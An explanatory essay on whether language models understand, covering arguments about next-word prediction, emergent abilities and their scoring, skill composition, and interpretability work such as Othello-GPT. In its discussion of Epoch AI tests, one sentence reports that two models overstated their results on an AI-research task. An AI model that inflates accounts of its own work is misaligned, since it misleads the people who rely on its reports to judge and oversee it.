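f(x₁ − x₂) + f(x₂ − x₁)

is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both inputs are the same. The phrase "just matrix multiplication" is therefore false if one takes it literally, and it leaves out a step that makes a large difference to what a network can do.

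Real language models also have mathematical limits. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) mentions proofs that the transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot solve certain computational problems unless developers change the design or let the model work in a different way. To argue from such a proof that language models cannot understand language, someone would have to show that understanding a sentence requires solving one of those problems.

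"Just statistics" is harder to assess because the phrase could mean many things. In the simplest case, a program counts how often each word follows each phrase and looks up the result. A language model can't work this way in general, because a table of past counts gives no prediction for a passage that has never occurred before. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, whereas the training text contains only trillions of tokens. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but there are still so many sensible ones that nearly every long passage is new. A model that predicts new passages well must use some more general method, and calling it "statistics" doesn't identify that method.

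### Objective, mechanism and ability

When people say that a model predicts the next word, they may be talking about its training objective, the mechanism that training produced, or what the finished model can do. For brains, it is easy to keep these apart:

| | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **What shaped it** | Natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants, and then learning | Training to reduce errors in predicting tokens, and then further training |
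| **Mechanism** | The activity of neurons and their connections | The calculations that the trained weights carry out |
| **Abilities** | Speaking, doing algebra, telling jokes | Translating, answering questions, writing programs |

Knowing that training reduced a language model's prediction errors does not explain how the model now makes its predictions. Similarly, human brains evolved through selection for reproduction, but knowing this does not explain how a person does algebra.

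Verbs provide a small example. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is". A network could learn to match the verb with the nearest noun, or it could learn to match it with the subject:

| Text so far | Nearest-noun rule | Subject rule |
|---|---|---|
| The key | is | is |
| The keys | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | is | are |

Suppose the training text contains only sentences like the first two. Error is commonly measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a network gives the correct verb a probability of 0.9 in every sentence, its error on each is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, whichever rule it uses. The training objective therefore doesn't favor either rule, although only the subject rule works for the third sentence.

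In a 2025 experiment of this kind, described by Millière and Buckner, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the subject came right next to the verb. The models still chose the correct verb in new sentences with many words between the two. They had learned something more like the subject rule, even though the nearest-noun rule would have worked just as well in training. Other networks do learn a shortcut, so researchers have to test a trained model or look inside it to find out which kind of rule it has learned.

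In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) observes that people who say a model can't really think often infer that it can't plan or will never discover anything new. People can check these predictions about its abilities by watching what models do, and the fact that a model's calculations consist of linear algebra is no reason not to.

### Training that does not aim at prediction

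For most current models, training involves more than next-word prediction. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. In one version, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns from these rankings to score answers as people would. The language model then writes more answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also give models mathematics and programming problems, and a program rewards correct solutions.

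This changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose that 60% of people who name the capital of Australia online write "Sydney" and 40% write "Canberra", which is correct. The best predictor of their answers gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" a probability of 0.4. Now suppose that a developer trains the model with a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". If p is the probability that the model answers "Canberra", its average reward is

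p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

This is highest when p = 1. The model that earns the most reward would be a very bad predictor of what people write.

The model still gives every token a probability, and the program still picks one token at a time. But the probability is now more like the model's chance of choosing that token, and is no longer an estimate of how an existing text continues. Calling this "prediction" describes the form of the output, and a person typing also produces one character at a time.

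The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield, compares such training with how the program AlphaZero learned chess. He tells Yascha Mounk, in the interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that AlphaZero played against itself and used the results to correct its estimates of which moves were good, so it did not need human games to copy. Hinton thinks language models can similarly generate their own training data, especially in mathematics, by reasoning about a problem and learning from what they find.

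"It just predicts the next word" is a poor description of what a model trained by reward has learned to do. But training by reward does not show that the model understands anything, since it might find a trick that earns the reward.

### Meaning and the statistics of words

The better sceptical arguments do not depend on the word "just" in "just predicts the next word". Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes that a system can understand meanings only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain why it works and behaves as it does. Titus calls this condition the Functioning Criterion, and allows that a system could meet it even if only physical or formal properties drive the system at the lowest level. The criterion therefore does not rule out brains, or computers in general, as the redescription fallacy would.

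Titus argues for a simpler explanation of why language models produce sensible text, called the Statistical Hypothesis. Because people use words meaningfully, what words mean correlates strongly with where they occur. A model that responded only to where words occur would therefore still produce text that looked meaningful. Under this hypothesis, a model's internal states could carry information about meaning that the model does not use, just as a tree's rings carry information about its age that the tree does not use.

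One of Titus's examples comes from an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. People tended to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in Word2Vec and two similar programs, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it.

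A toy version with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let the first number measure how often a word occurs near talk of politics, and the second how often it occurs near talk of banking. Suppose that "feminist" is (1, 0), "bank teller" is (0, 1), "feminist bank teller" is their average, (0.5, 0.5), and the description of Linda is (4, 1). Bhatia compared such lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

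| | Cosine with the description of Linda |
|---|---|
| **Feminist** | 0.97 |
| **Feminist bank teller** | 0.86 |
| **Bank teller** | 0.24 |

The program makes the same mistake as people, but its calculation doesn't depend on what a feminist is or what a bank teller does. Bhatia suggested that people might make such judgements using similar representations. Titus replies that people judge how typical Linda is of actual feminists and bank tellers, whereas the program needs only the positions of words. Titus explains in a similar way how the language model GPT-3 summarised articles. Writers repeat their main terms, put important points at the start of paragraphs and use phrases such as "I will argue that", so a program can find the main ideas without understanding them.

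Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023) argue in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, so a model that captures those patterns can write like a person without having a mind. They accept that the statistics of text reflect some meaning, but not all of it, because written words are only one part of how people use language.

The Statistical Hypothesis explains Word2Vec well because it shows how a program could reach the answer from the positions of words. It explains less about current language models. Titus counts the probability that a certain word comes next among the statistical properties a model might respond to. But every good predictor responds to that property, including a person who predicts the end of a sentence because she understands the beginning. When a model answers a question that nobody has asked before, we need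 to know how it arrived at the probability. Until the hypothesis specifies a method, it is hard to say whether it is simpler than the alternative.

Titus considers the possibility that a model predicts well *because* training has made it sensitive to meaning, and calls this the most interesting reply. To show this, researchers would have to change the model's internal states that seem to stand for meanings and find that meanings explain the results better than word positions do. Titus found no convincing evidence of that kind at the time, but did not claim to have shown that models lack understanding. The dispute is therefore partly about which explanation to accept by default, and evidence about the mechanisms inside trained models could settle it.

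Titus also doubted that reinforcement learning had changed much. InstructGPT, a model whose training resembled ChatGPT's, gave truthful answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test. Nearly all of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with replies such as "I have no comment." OpenAI, which made both models, said at the time that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no source of truth. That reason for doubt is weaker for models trained on problems with checkable answers, at least in subjects where such problems exist.

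Other sceptics focus on how models fail. Millière and Buckner explain that, on this view, a model's success depends on whether the task is similar enough to its training examples. These sceptics point to cases in which a trivial change of wording makes performance collapse. Such failures are better evidence about understanding than any description of the training objective, because they concern what the model can do. They suggest that the particular model does not understand the particular task. But a system can also fail at something it understands because of an unrelated difficulty, so researchers need to vary the tasks carefully.

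### Does good prediction require understanding?

Hinton, by contrast, argues in the interview with Mounk that training language models to predict words "forces them to understand what's being said". He grants that a mediocre predictor could use a table of phrases to find that "chips" commonly follows "fish and", but he says a system can predict really well only by understanding what the person is saying. On the Big Technology Podcast in June 2026, he said, "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question", as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* records.

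The brief version is false as it stands. A pocket calculator can answer "What is 17 × 23?", and a student with a stolen answer key can pass an exam without understanding the subject. Hinton's fuller statement avoids these cases, because he is talking about a system that you can ask *any* question. His argument is then roughly this:

1. A system can predict the next word really well, across texts and questions of every kind, only if it understands them.
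2. Language models can do this.
3. Therefore language models understand.

The first premise is plausible for some sentences. Suppose a story says that Anna left her keys in the red tin, Ben moved them to the blue tin while she was out, and when she returned she looked for them in the *red* tin. Keeping track of where the keys are and where Anna thinks they are helps a great deal in predicting "red". But Hinton supports the premise mainly by contrasting understanding with a table of phrases. A model might instead, as Titus suspects, use regularities in language that are much richer than a table but still fall short of understanding.

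It is also unclear how good "really good" has to be. Most words in a text are fairly easy to predict from grammar and topic. Suppose understanding helps with only one token in a hundred, where it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.3 to 0.9. The error on each of those tokens falls by ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, but the average error over the whole text falls by only about 0.011. A model without understanding could therefore score nearly as well overall as a model with it.

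Training pushes a model towards even small improvements, which add up over trillions of tokens. This is the best reason to take Hinton's argument seriously. A method that works for many stories about keys, tins and mistaken beliefs would reduce the prediction error more than a separate trick for each story. But training may not find such a method, so it does not guarantee understanding.

People can also say something suitable without much understanding. In the blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the author admits to spending much of the time in research meetings on "glorified autocomplete", in the style of a well-trained chatbot. A fluent reply in a familiar situation is therefore weak evidence of understanding in a person or a model, and good answers to many unfamiliar questions are stronger evidence.

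On an ability-based account of understanding, the first premise is almost true by definition, but a model-based account also requires the right internal representations. Hinton described such representations to Mounk, saying that the meaning of "cat" is a large set of active features, such as being animate, hairy and about the size of a breadbox. R&D World reports his view that language models use a network of many layers to predict words from features like these, and quotes him as concluding, "So it's not just autocomplete". Researchers can test this claim about the mechanism separately from the quality of the predictions.

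Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, also quotes Hinton as saying that today's models are already conscious. The argument from prediction supports that conclusion only if understanding requires consciousness. Masley argues that current models understand but does not assume that they have subjective experience.

### Does the arithmetic leave understanding with anything to do?

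Someone could accept that the bare argument is a fallacy and still think that the arithmetic makes understanding irrelevant. If the weights and the input fully explain why a model wrote "red", it seems that nothing remains for the model's understanding to explain. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument of this kind about minds in general, known as the exclusion argument:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
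2. Mental properties depend on physical properties but are not identical to them.
3. No event has two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as a death from two bullets that strike at once.
4. Therefore mental properties do not cause physical events.

The argument applies to people as well as to language models. If a friend reads the story about Anna and says "red", the movements of ions in his nerves and muscles fully explain the sound. By the same reasoning, his understanding of the story had nothing to do with what he said. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has to reject one of the premises, and may then be unable to use the argument against models.

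Kim aimed the argument at philosophers who accept the second premise, and he thought one could often reject it. Biologists defined a gene as whatever passes on inherited characteristics, and then discovered that stretches of DNA do this. The gene and the DNA are not competing causes of blue eyes, because in this case the gene *is* the DNA. Kim thought the same approach would probably work for states such as beliefs and intentions, but not for what experiences feel like. If understanding is an ability to use words and connect facts, it belongs with beliefs and intentions. The arithmetic that enabled a model to keep track of Anna's keys would then be the way the model understood the story, so the arithmetic and the understanding would not be competing causes.

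This leaves the question of when a high-level description is true and when it is only a manner of speaking. In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list of them. One of his examples was a glider in the Game of Life. Applying the rules to every cell of a 200-by-200 grid for 400 steps takes 16 million small calculations. But a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one can predict that it will have moved 100 cells. The shortcut fails if the glider hits something, but Dennett thought the saved effort was worth occasional errors. He also imagined a vast pattern on the grid that played chess. Someone who knew the game could often predict the pattern's next move by considering what a good player would do, without tracking the cells.

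Scientists in many fields describe a system by a few high-level variables that still predict what it does, a practice known as coarse-graining. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of calculating the Earth's path around the Sun from the position and velocity of the planet's centre of mass, without knowing where any of its atoms are. The post compares calling a language model "just next-token prediction" with calling a person "just a collection of atoms". The comparison shows that a low-level description can be true without being the only true one, but it does not show that "understands" is a true description of any particular model.

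Dennett's idea suggests a way to test that. Suppose you tell a model the rules of an invented library: loans last 14 days, the fine is 50p for each day after that, and children pay nothing. You then ask what a nine-year-old owes after keeping a book for 20 days. If the model understands the rules, you can predict that it will answer "nothing", and that the answer will change to £3 if the borrower is 30, without looking at the model's weights. If your predictions keep coming true when you change the ages, the dates and the wording, "it understands the rules" describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense. If rewording the question without changing its meaning makes the answers go wrong, "it responds to familiar phrases" is the better description.

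Dennett's standard is generous because it depends on what a system does. Critics who think understanding needs consciousness or a particular kind of mechanism will want more than successful predictions about library fines. But they would have to say what is missing, and it isn't enough to point out that the model predicts one token at a time, because it does that whether it passes or fails the test.

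## Three-digit addition and abilities that appear as models grow

Large language models can often do things that smaller models of the same design cannot. A well-known early example is three-digit addition. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in several sizes in 2020, and researchers tested each one by showing it a few worked sums and asking for the answer to a new one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlights that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. By contrast, a model's average error in predicting text falls so steadily with size that a simple formula describes it. Ganguli and colleagues compared this difference in predictability to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

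*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest version of the model got every two-digit sum right but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones. Someone who understands how to carry a digit can add numbers of any length on paper, so GPT-3 either lacked the general method or could not apply it reliably. Later models do far better, and the result now matters mainly because of the argument it started.

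In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Scores typically stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose well above chance. One example is the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later succeeded. A model's failure at a task is therefore weak evidence that larger models of the same kind will fail too.

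Wei and colleagues use "emergent" to compare large models with smaller ones, whereas in the emergence argument, the comparison is between a whole and its parts. No single unit of GPT-3 can add three-digit numbers, whatever the size of the model, so even if the smallest model could add them, the ability would belong only to the whole.

### How a strict test can make steady progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, then

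accuracy = pᴸ

For an answer of four tokens, steady progress on each token looks like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all four are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.4 |

The first column rises and the last column falls in equal steps, but the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Running the same formula backwards on GPT-3's results gives a pattern that looks much less dramatic. If every answer had four tokens, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to chances of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95 of getting each token right. The largest model was also more than 13 times the size of the next largest, with no models in between to show how the ability developed.

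Errors in real sums are not independent, since a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. They therefore tested the idea on GPT-3 models by asking them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or changed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also used larger tests, because a model that is right once in a thousand times will probably score zero on 100 sums. On the larger tests, even the small models did better than chance.

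Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even though the answer is a single letter. If a model picks whichever of two options it assigns the higher probability, raising the probability of the correct option from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice scoring or exact matching. They also deliberately created the same effect in networks that improved steadily at recognising handwritten characters. These networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they were scored only on whether they classified every image in a set correctly.

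Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores were still close to chance. But they said this did not explain why the scores rose sharply when they did. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models *cannot* have such abilities.

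### What the scoring does not explain

Partial credit can also mislead. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers 2,724 when the correct sum is 9,724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The number of wrong tokens may therefore fall smoothly and hide the point at which a model becomes able to add. Berti and colleagues also note that some jumps in performance remain even with partial credit, including one in French-to-English translation.

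Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on two large multiple-choice exams, one of them in Chinese. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount. On this account, a model's abilities depend on how well it has learned to predict text, and size matters because it helps with that.

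A third explanation is chance. Training starts from random weights, and in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times from different starting points. The networks practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If 20% of small networks, 50% of medium ones and 80% of large ones learn the skill, a researcher who trains one of each could easily see two failures followed by a success, and conclude that the ability needs a large network. Most researchers train only one model of each size because large ones are expensive.

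Zhao and colleagues still saw the two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring had not created them. There was also a real minimum size, since successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers. They also randomised the last part of two existing language models and retrained each 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, again split into two groups, but in most of the failed runs it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A jump in exam scores can therefore come from learning the answer format, which is little evidence that a model understands the subject.

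Chance may also explain why jumps tend to disappear in large samples. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of how several thousand publicly available models performed on 12 tests. No test showed a sharp transition as model size increased, although the curves rose and fell in complicated ways. An average over many models can be smooth even if each model either has a skill or lacks it.

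Strict scoring can produce false jumps, and by late 2026 most of the dispute had moved on to other questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since others appear in continuous measures and in networks' internal activity. According to the review, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

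In an interview with Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, Schaeffer went further than the paper and said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Smooth improvement doesn't support that conclusion. For example, the number of patterns a Hopfield network can store rises steadily with the number of units, but each memory is stored across the network rather than in any one unit.

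### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think that both sides have been looking in the wrong place. In their view, a system has an emergent property only if a coarse-grained description, one that uses a few high-level variables, is enough to predict what the system does. They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling.** Adding more components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
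2. **Criticality.** A rapid change, such as water freezing, produces an organisation that needs a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system forms compact internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases.** The system discovers a set of basic elements, like the letters of an alphabet, from which it can build up many different patterns.
5. **Generalisation.** What the system acquires on one task helps it to do different tasks.

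Berti and colleagues adopt much of this view and call an abrupt curve "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence. It isn't necessary because a good high-level description can exist without any jump. For example, engineers predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass, ignoring the individual molecules. A jump also isn't sufficient. A half-written program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last instruction, and then it works perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues point out that nobody would call this emergence, because the programmer built the ability piece by piece.

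That possibility is more of a worry for language models than for crystals. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed it to and its atoms all follow the same simple rules. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in a lot of structure from their surroundings. Training adjusts each of a language model's weights separately, using an enormous amount of human-written text. An ability might then be a huge collection of special cases from that text, with no simpler organisation behind it.

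Test scores cannot show whether GPT-3's ability to add is emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. There are only a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and a network with 175 billion parameters could store the answer for each pair. GPT-3's training text is unlikely to have contained all the answers, but the model could have learned many partial tricks. Another network with the same score might represent the digits and the carry, and use the same procedure for every sum. Only that network's ability would be emergent in their sense, and telling the two apart requires examining how they work inside. Krakauer and colleagues mention a few promising cases, such as a network that seems to represent the board in the game of Othello, but consider the evidence incomplete.

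Havlík agrees that the argument about scores misses the point, but he is more willing to call the abilities of language models emergent. He observes that if engineers had built only very large models, nobody would have seen an ability appear with size, though its causes would have been the same. He thinks these abilities are emergent because they belong to the whole network, arise from interactions among simple components, and cannot be worked out from the behaviour of each component. He also stresses how sensitive these systems are, citing a study which found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect training as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones.

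Another proposal is that the sudden abilities are all one ability, learning from the examples in a prompt. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Lu and colleagues on 22 tasks, in which models without such examples did little better than guessing on all but two. Havlík replies that a prompt is just an input, and that a network does nothing without inputs. This is a fair reply, since a person who can follow a new card game after seeing two rounds has an ability that other people may lack. But it doesn't refute Lu and colleagues' practical point that one general skill may account for many seemingly separate abilities.

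Havlík is right in the broad sense of "emergent", but the four-unit memory was emergent in that sense too. Krakauer and colleagues' standard is more informative because it tests whether an ability depends on a general method. But an ability can be real before anyone has found its mechanism, just as people could do arithmetic long before anyone knew about neurons.

### A theory of combined skills

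Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to explain how better prediction could lead to new abilities. They observe that much of a model's prediction error is unavoidable, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The rest, called excess error, reflects what the model has failed to understand. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of 0.5 has an excess error of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the question of who feared violence.

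The theory then assumes that understanding a passage requires a random combination drawn from a long list of skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or recognising irony. It also assumes that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the passage, and that the model's mistakes on these questions closely track its excess error. The model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about passages that need that skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is the share it answers correctly about passages that need all the skills in the combination.

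According to the formula that Arora and Goyal use for prediction error, making both the model and its training text ten times larger cuts the excess error roughly in half. Their proof uses the mathematics of random graphs, but a simpler calculation gives the idea. Suppose that a model fails to apply any one skill 10% of the time and that its failures are independent:

| Size of model and training text | Fails at one skill | Fails at a pair of skills | Fails at four skills together |
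|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 10 times larger | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 100 times larger | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

Each tenfold increase lets the model handle twice as many skills at once with the same reliability. The arithmetic is like that of the metric objection, because success again depends on getting several things right together, but here the requirement comes from the task. For example, understanding an ironic argument about probability requires understanding both the irony and the probability.

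The theory also gives a reason to think that models do more than memorise. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion possible combinations of four, far more than any training text could illustrate. A model that is competent at even a tenth of them must be able to handle combinations it has never seen. The theory starts from the assumption that prediction error keeps falling on new text, which already includes new combinations of skills. It does not explain how a network handles them.

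To test the idea, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, asked chatbots to write a few sentences that combined randomly chosen skills and a randomly chosen topic. One request was for a short text about duelling that used a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group) and some everyday physics. GPT-4, then the model behind the best version of ChatGPT, compared the certainty of its victory to an object falling to the ground and blamed any possible defeat on uneven terrain. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to write such a text themselves. Most of the chatbots struggled with even three skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five, and Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* reports that it succeeded with six about 10% to 15% of the time. Based on how rare the skills and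 topics are in ordinary text, Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of its successes with five skills, and most of those with six, used combinations absent from its training data.

Hinton told the magazine that this showed GPT-4 was "much more than a mere stochastic parrot", a reference to a 2021 paper that Emily Bender co-wrote. That paper claimed that language models stitch together pieces of text they have already seen, and that they do so without reference to meaning. If the first claim implies that models can only repeat familiar combinations, *Skill-Mix* is good evidence against it. The results have less bearing on the second claim. GPT-4 received a definition and an example of every skill, and it graded many of the answers, with people checking a sample. Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the world could accept all the results and still say GPT-4 had combined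 words in a new way without knowing what a duel is.

Later studies found that models can combine skills, but unevenly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed models through training and found that combined skills reliably appeared after their simpler component skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 8/2 + 3 = 7. After reinforcement learning on problems with three or four numbers, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70% of problems with five numbers and about 40% of those with six, given 32 attempts at each. Models could also solve types of problem withheld from training, such as those of the form A/B + C.

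Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, showed several open models examples of two simple tasks in a prompt and then gave them a task that combined both. A prompt might show some words changing into capitals and others changing into their opposites, and then ask for both changes at once. Extra examples of the simple tasks could make the models worse at the combined task, because the models had trouble telling which skill belonged to which step. People sometimes make this mistake too, but more examples would not usually hinder someone who understood both tasks.

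### Is it intelligence or only capability?

Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models have many capabilities, as a pocket calculator does, but they define intelligence as doing more with less, by using a few compact ideas to solve a wide range of problems. Their example is the inverse square law, under which a quantity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists used it for gravity and then, with small changes, for electric charge, sound and light. A calculator cannot adapt its method for square roots to anything else. In September 2025 Krakauer and colleagues called emergent intelligence of this kind "an unproven feature" of language models.

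A year later, models were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Nobody had found a proof of local smoothing before, so the models could not have memorised one. A computer has checked every step of their proof. A calculator carries out a method that an engineer already knows, so comparing the models to one no longer works well.

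Krakauer and colleagues wrote that every elegant method has a brute-force alternative, and they expected language models to be very useful for problems that need one. The simplest kind of brute force, trying one possible text after another, cannot explain the proofs. In December 2026 the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, described a five-page paper in which Anthropic's model Claude answered another famous question. There are so many possible five-page texts that no computer could search through them without a good sense of which ideas were promising. That sense is a large part of what people mean when they say a mathematician understands a problem. But a short proof can come from a wasteful search, so its length does not show that the model did more with less.

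Some evidence about efficiency comes from research on AI. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks. The model chose its experiments well enough to need less than half the computing power of the best human attempt. This comparison measures how efficiently the model used experiments, not the energy used to train and run it.

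Other tests support the sceptics. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and the other 2%, and both overstated their results.

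These failures are evidence against the idea that models have a general intelligence they can apply to anything. The proofs are still evidence of mathematical ability, because a brilliant mathematician may also be bad at picking out the main point of a report. One possible explanation is that a proof is either right or wrong, so developers can train models on millions of problems with checkable answers, but nobody can automatically check whether a research idea is good. If so, models may have learned to reason very well in some subjects without acquiring the judgement that people apply across subjects.

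The 2025 verdict therefore combines two claims that should be judged separately. It is no longer plausible that language models can only solve problems whose solutions are already in their training text. If understanding is a kind of ability, proving a conjecture that experts could not prove is strong evidence of understanding the mathematics involved. But it is still unproven whether models reach such results through a few compact ideas that they can use elsewhere. We cannot settle that from the proofs and the failures at Epoch AI without evidence about what happens inside the networks.

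## What has been found inside trained networks

Anyone with a trained network's weights can record every activation while the network runs, change any of those activations and run it again. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses this access to find out how networks produce their answers. Two networks with the same test scores may work in very different ways, so the field can supply the kind of evidence needed for the attribution claim.

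### Reading and changing activations

The basic tool is a probe, a small separate program that tries to read some variable from a network's activations. Suppose you want to know whether a network that reads stories keeps track of whether a door is open. You run it on thousands of stories, record the activations in one layer each time, and label each record "open" or "closed". An automatic procedure then searches for weights and a constant that make the score

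score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

positive for open doors and negative for closed ones. If there were only three activations, with weights of 1, −1 and 2 and b = −2, the activations (2, 0, 1) would score 2, for "open", and (1, 3, 0) would score −4, for "closed". The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call such a direction a feature when it stands for a property or a thing.

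If the probe also works on new stories, the activations carry information about the door, but the network may not use it. A complicated probe might also compute the answer itself. Given the moves of a board game, for example, a large enough probe could learn the rules and reconstruct the board. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they check whether the same probe works on an untrained network with random weights.

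An intervention gives stronger evidence because it is an experiment, not just a correlation. You change the activations so that the probe reads something different, then let the network finish its calculation. In the example, subtracting half of each weight from the matching activation turns (2, 0, 1) into (1.5, 0.5, 0), which scores −1, meaning "closed". If the network would have predicted that the cat wanders out, but now predicts that it scratches at the door, the activations you changed were affecting what it wrote. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.

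### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known use of both methods involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds a square.

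Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a token such as "E3". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input showed that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because a copy trained without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unfamiliar games.

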